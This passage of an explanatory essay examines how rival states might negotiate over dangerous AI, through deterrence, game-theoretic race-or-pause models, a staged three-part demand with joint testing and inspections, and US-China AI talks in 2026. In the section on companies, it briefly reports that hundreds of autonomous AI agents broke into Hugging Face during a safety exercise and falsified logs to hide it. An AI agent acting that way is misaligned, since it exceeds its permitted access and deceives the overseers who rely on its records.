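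Defenders of MAIM reply that large projects are hard to hide. They estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. This is a good answer to worries about secret construction, but it is less convincing about secret progress inside a known data centre, because satellite photographs can't show a better training method.

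*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence might slow AI progress but probably couldn't halt it permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. An attack might also make a project harder to inspect, as happened with Iran's uranium in 2025.

### Reassuring a frightened rival

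The state that is ahead can also try to make its rivals less afraid. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could do this if it looked likely to develop powerful AI well before anyone else. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other states' survival, even when its AI systems would make this easy. They claim only that this strategy deserves to be compared with the others, not that it is the best.

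They identify two reasons why a promise of restraint is hard to believe. The first is the "power shift problem", a severe case of the commitment problem. A penalty large enough to discourage a government today may be trivial once AI has made that government much stronger. Suppose a government would lose 10 on some scale by breaking a public promise and gain 5 by subduing its rivals. Its rivals can then believe the promise. If AI raises the gain to 100, they no longer can, because an aggressive government would willingly make the promise while it waited.

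The second is the "type shift problem". The present leaders may prove that they are peaceful by making a sacrifice, but others may be in charge in four years, and the same leaders may want different things when they have more power.

Patell and Guest therefore also discuss what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to subdue its rivals even if it wanted to. The strongest of these are speculative and depend on technology that nobody has built yet. One measure a government could begin now is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that describe how AI models should behave. This would be a weak guarantee on its own, because a later government could have the specifications rewritten.

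But complete reassurance may be unnecessary. Rivals do not know whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain one, or whether it would use that advantage against them. The United States only has to lower their fear below the level at which they would start a war, and keep it there until the situation changes, perhaps because the rivals have caught up. Similarly, a staged demand only has to make both governments willing to wait for the next stage, and can leave open what either will do with AI in 2040.

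### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest alone would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The choice also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain they are that anyone can build superintelligence. The most important quantity is C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1.

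A simplified version with invented odds illustrates the reasoning. Two evenly matched states each win half the time if they make the same choice. If only one of them races, it wins 90 percent of the time. Losing safely is worth 0. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses expects

0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.765 − 0.135C.

This is more than 0.5 as long as C is below about 2. If the other state is racing, racing too gives an expected payoff of 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing gives 0.1 − 0.135C, so racing is better until C reaches about 22.

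If C is below 2, both states race, although both would do better if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Preemption". In "Trust", where C is between 2 and 22, each state prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause and to race if it expects the other to race. If C is above 22, each state pauses whatever the other does. The model also has a fourth world, "Subversion", in which one state has a clear lead but pauses for fear of a catastrophe, while the other races to catch up.

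A staged demand has the best chance in the "Trust" world, because inspections and matching concessions can change what each side expects of the other. In "Preemption", both governments would want to cheat even if they were certain of each other's plans, so stages could delay the race only if someone enforced them. In "Subversion", the leading state would have good reason to suspect that the demand was a trick to help the other side catch up.

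The paper argues that the perceived danger is rising, which would make a pause more likely. It cites expert statements and opinion polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But C in the model is the cost as governments see it, and September statements by Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry suggest that neither government yet considers it very high. The 15 percent risk is also a rough estimate based on surveys of researchers.

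Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary pauses for another reason. Proponents usually want development to stop when tests detect dangerous abilities such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Roussel and colleagues accept that self-interest may not be enough and that a lack of verification could still defeat a moratorium.

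Knowing more about a rival's AI progress can also make a race more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work by Armstrong and others, which found that states spend less on safety when they know too much about a rival's progress. In Roussel and colleagues' own model, states race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Deterrence by sabotage, by contrast, depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. Joint tests could therefore calm a government by showing that a rival's model is less capable than it feared, or alarm it by showing how close the rival has come.

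### A demand in three stages

Suppose a company in state B is about to release a new model. State A's intelligence service believes the model could find and exploit weaknesses in A's power grid. A's government does not want to attack a data centre, but is not ready to accept the release either. It could make a staged conditional demand that runs over 180 days.

| Stage | What A asks | How A checks | What A gives | What follows refusal |
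|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and a hold, 30 days | B shares its safety test results and keeps the model from the public and from its own armed forces | A looks for signs of use, and B hands over usage records | The same notice and hold for A's next model, and no sabotage or new sanctions | A makes its objection public and asks its allies to bar the model from their markets |
| Joint testing, 60 days | Experts from both states test the model for an agreed list of dangerous abilities, and the hold continues | The experts run the tests on B's computers and record a digital fingerprint of the model | The same access to A's best model | A and its allies restrict sales of chips and cloud computing to B |
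| Talks on limits, 90 days | B negotiates limits on uses and on future training, and the hold continues | Inspectors visit the largest data centres and compare their chips with sales records | The same limits, and an end to any sanctions from the earlier stages | A chooses between accepting the release and using coercion |

The demand would put off A's hardest choice for up to six months. If B refused at once, A would still have a next step short of sabotage, as the northern state did after its neighbour turned away the inspectors. But the steps have to offer B something of value. A would lose money and time in a matching hold, so the hold would be more believable than a statement of good intentions.

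The first stage is the easiest to check, at least in part. A could quickly find out if the company started selling access. It would have much more trouble learning whether B's army was using the model or whether the company was using it for its own research, both of which Belfield would count as deployment. B's usage records would help only if A had reason to think they were complete.

The fingerprint in the second stage is a short code calculated from the model's files. It would show whether B had swapped in a weaker version between tests, but not whether B had a stronger model elsewhere. A would also have to trust that the experts were seeing the model's full abilities, and B would have to trust that they were not learning how to copy it.

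The states would probably argue over the list of tests itself. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers said that the more precisely a threshold is defined, the less well it captures the danger it is meant to capture. One described such red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". An exact pass mark would stop A from inventing new objections, but a dangerous model might still pass, while a vague one would invite a quarrel like the one that followed resolution 1441 on Iraq. It would probably be safest to agree on the tests and the judges during the first 30 days, and to treat a failure as a subject for the talks rather than grounds for punishment.

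Joint testing is difficult even between allies. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It would probably be even less willing to let a rival's experts test them.

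The third stage would need the most intrusive checks. Belfield suggests advance notice of large training runs, sensors in data centres, interviews with scientists and protection for whistleblowers. He also mentions a shared lock that would let either state block a particular computation, modelled on the devices that prevent one person from arming a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AI system could inspect a facility's code and report only whether the facility was creating dangerous new models, so that no foreign inspector saw any secrets. They call this speculative, and both governments would first have to agree that the inspecting system could be trusted. The states could start building these arrangements within ninety days but probably couldn't finish them.

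### Holding the release or the training

In this example the company keeps the model from users, but nothing stops it from training a better one. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated how fast the length of the tasks that leading models can complete is growing. Length here means the time a skilled person would need for the task. By this estimate it doubles about every four months. If that pace continued, it would grow over 180 days by a factor of

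2^(180 ÷ 122) ≈ 2.8,

since four months is about 122 days. The unrounded estimate, 4.2 months, gives just under 2.7.

Suppose B's best model can complete 10-hour tasks when the hold begins. After the first 30 days, B's laboratories would have a model that could complete tasks of about 12 hours, and by the end of the joint tests, about 17. The experts would have spent two months examining a model that was already out of date. After 180 days, B would have a model that could complete 28-hour tasks, and if the talks failed, it could release that model instead of the one A had objected to.

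A hold on training would prevent much of this, but only if it applied to both states. The table assumes that A is four months behind B, that both progress at the same rate, and that a state makes no progress while its training is on hold.

| Arrangement | B after 180 days | A after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| B holds its release and both keep training | 28 hours | 14 hours |
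| B stops training and A continues | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| Both stop training | 10 hours | 5 hours |

If only B stopped, A would catch up after about four months and then overtake it. B would be foolish to agree unless badly frightened. If both stopped, the gap between them would stay the same, but both would lose ground to any third country that carried on. Some progress would continue anyway, because researchers can improve their methods and get more out of existing models without a large training run.

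A training hold is also harder to check than a hold on release, because a release is public, while a data centre training a new model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, and A would have to let B's inspectors check A's own chips too.

Task length does not measure military power. Armed forces may take years to find a use for a model that can handle tasks 2.8 times as long, while a small improvement might be just enough to let a model break into a well-defended network. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that a lead of several months could become a massive strategic advantage, but notes that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines. The calculation shows only that a hold on release leaves plenty of time for whatever A fears to get worse.

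### Secret progress

The worst case for A is a second project that it does not know about. B could accept the hold, open the declared model to the testers and put its best scientists to work on the secret project. Chip and electricity records would make such a project hard to hide as long as leading models need enormous data centres. These records would be less useful if someone learned to train a comparable model with far fewer chips.

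A could reduce the danger by spying as well as inspecting, and by asking to interview named scientists, as the UN did in Iraq. But B may have no second project, and it could not prove this, just as Iraq could not prove it had no banned weapons. If A treated every unanswered question as evidence of hidden work, B would gain little by cooperating. The two governments would need to decide in advance how much doubt they would accept.

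### Fear of falling behind

A government may reject even a well-designed stage because waiting itself seems dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to develop AI with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, attacking first is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the first strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage the enemy does if it retaliates, and I is the cost of the attack. With an I of 1 and a π of 0.5, victory must be worth more than 102 if D is 100, and more than 1,002 if D is 1,000. The more terrible the retaliation, the better it is to wait, and a state that waits survives.

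In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting offers no such safety. If the leader succeeds, it dominates the follower completely, and if it loses control of its system, the follower shares the disaster. Greater danger therefore deters states much less. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes almost everything. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that AI could give any state such an advantage, partly because the state would still have to prevent nuclear retaliation. If the winner's advantage is smaller, a 180-day delay is much easier to accept.

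Each side in the example could feel that it was losing by the delay. B's laboratories would pull further ahead of A's in absolute terms, while B's company would lose sales and B's government might worry about competitors in other countries. The Japanese high command faced a similar calculation in 1941, and an American truce that offered very little oil was unlikely to change it. A should therefore expect to offer B something in return for each stage, perhaps chips, access to its market or a share in the research.

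### An insincere yes

B might accept the demand only to gain time. It could keep to every term for 180 days, refuse any limits at the end, and then release the stronger model. Or it could behave as Syria did after 2013, answering each request late and incompletely without ever openly refusing.

A cannot rule this out, but it can arrange the stages so that each one gives it something B cannot take back. The first stage would give it test results. In the second, its engineers would learn which kinds of attack the model was good at and could begin repairing the power grid. If they used the six months well, A would have less to fear from the release even if the talks failed. If A did nothing in that time, it would only have delayed the crisis, and would then face a more capable model.

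The demand might be insincere too. A could be hoping to catch up, or it might expect B to refuse, which would help A persuade its allies to impose sanctions. B could test this by accepting on condition that A put its own best model under the same hold. A government that sincerely feared B's model should find this condition annoying but acceptable, so if A refused, its motives would look much worse.

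### Companies

A's demand would go to B's government, but a company would have built the model. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that the American government can stop a release within days. It could be harder to hold one back for six months at the request of a foreign rival, because the company would have to answer to customers and investors, and might go to court. B's government may not know what its companies are training.

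Once a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can copy and run the model, and no later agreement can undo that. So a hold would have to start before the weights are published. If the company instead runs the model on its own computers, it can switch the model off later.

A company could also break the hold by accident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to conceal it. If something similar happened during the 30-day hold, A would have to decide whether B had cheated, and might well assume that it had. According to research that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of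 American state power. Before the first stage began, the two governments would therefore need a way to report accidents quickly.

### The American and Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have begun to set up something of this kind. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would start discussing AI. He said they could do so "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). If Bessent meant this, the American government might be less willing to talk in Belfield's scenario, where its rival is about to deploy.

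After a second summit, in Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

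Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on.

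On 10 November Bessent said he also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the 19th. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found that no written statement after the talks mentioned this.

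On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute had told WYSO in September that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety was supposed to look like while Washington limited China's access to computing power. In a staged demand, the United States could offer some of that access in return for a hold.

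The incident channel could carry the notice in the first stage of a demand like A's, although neither government has promised to tell the other about new models. Exchanging testing methods would help prepare for the second stage, but it would not let either country's experts examine the other's models. Nothing announced by late November provided for a hold on releases or training, inspections of data centres, or limits on what either country may build. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
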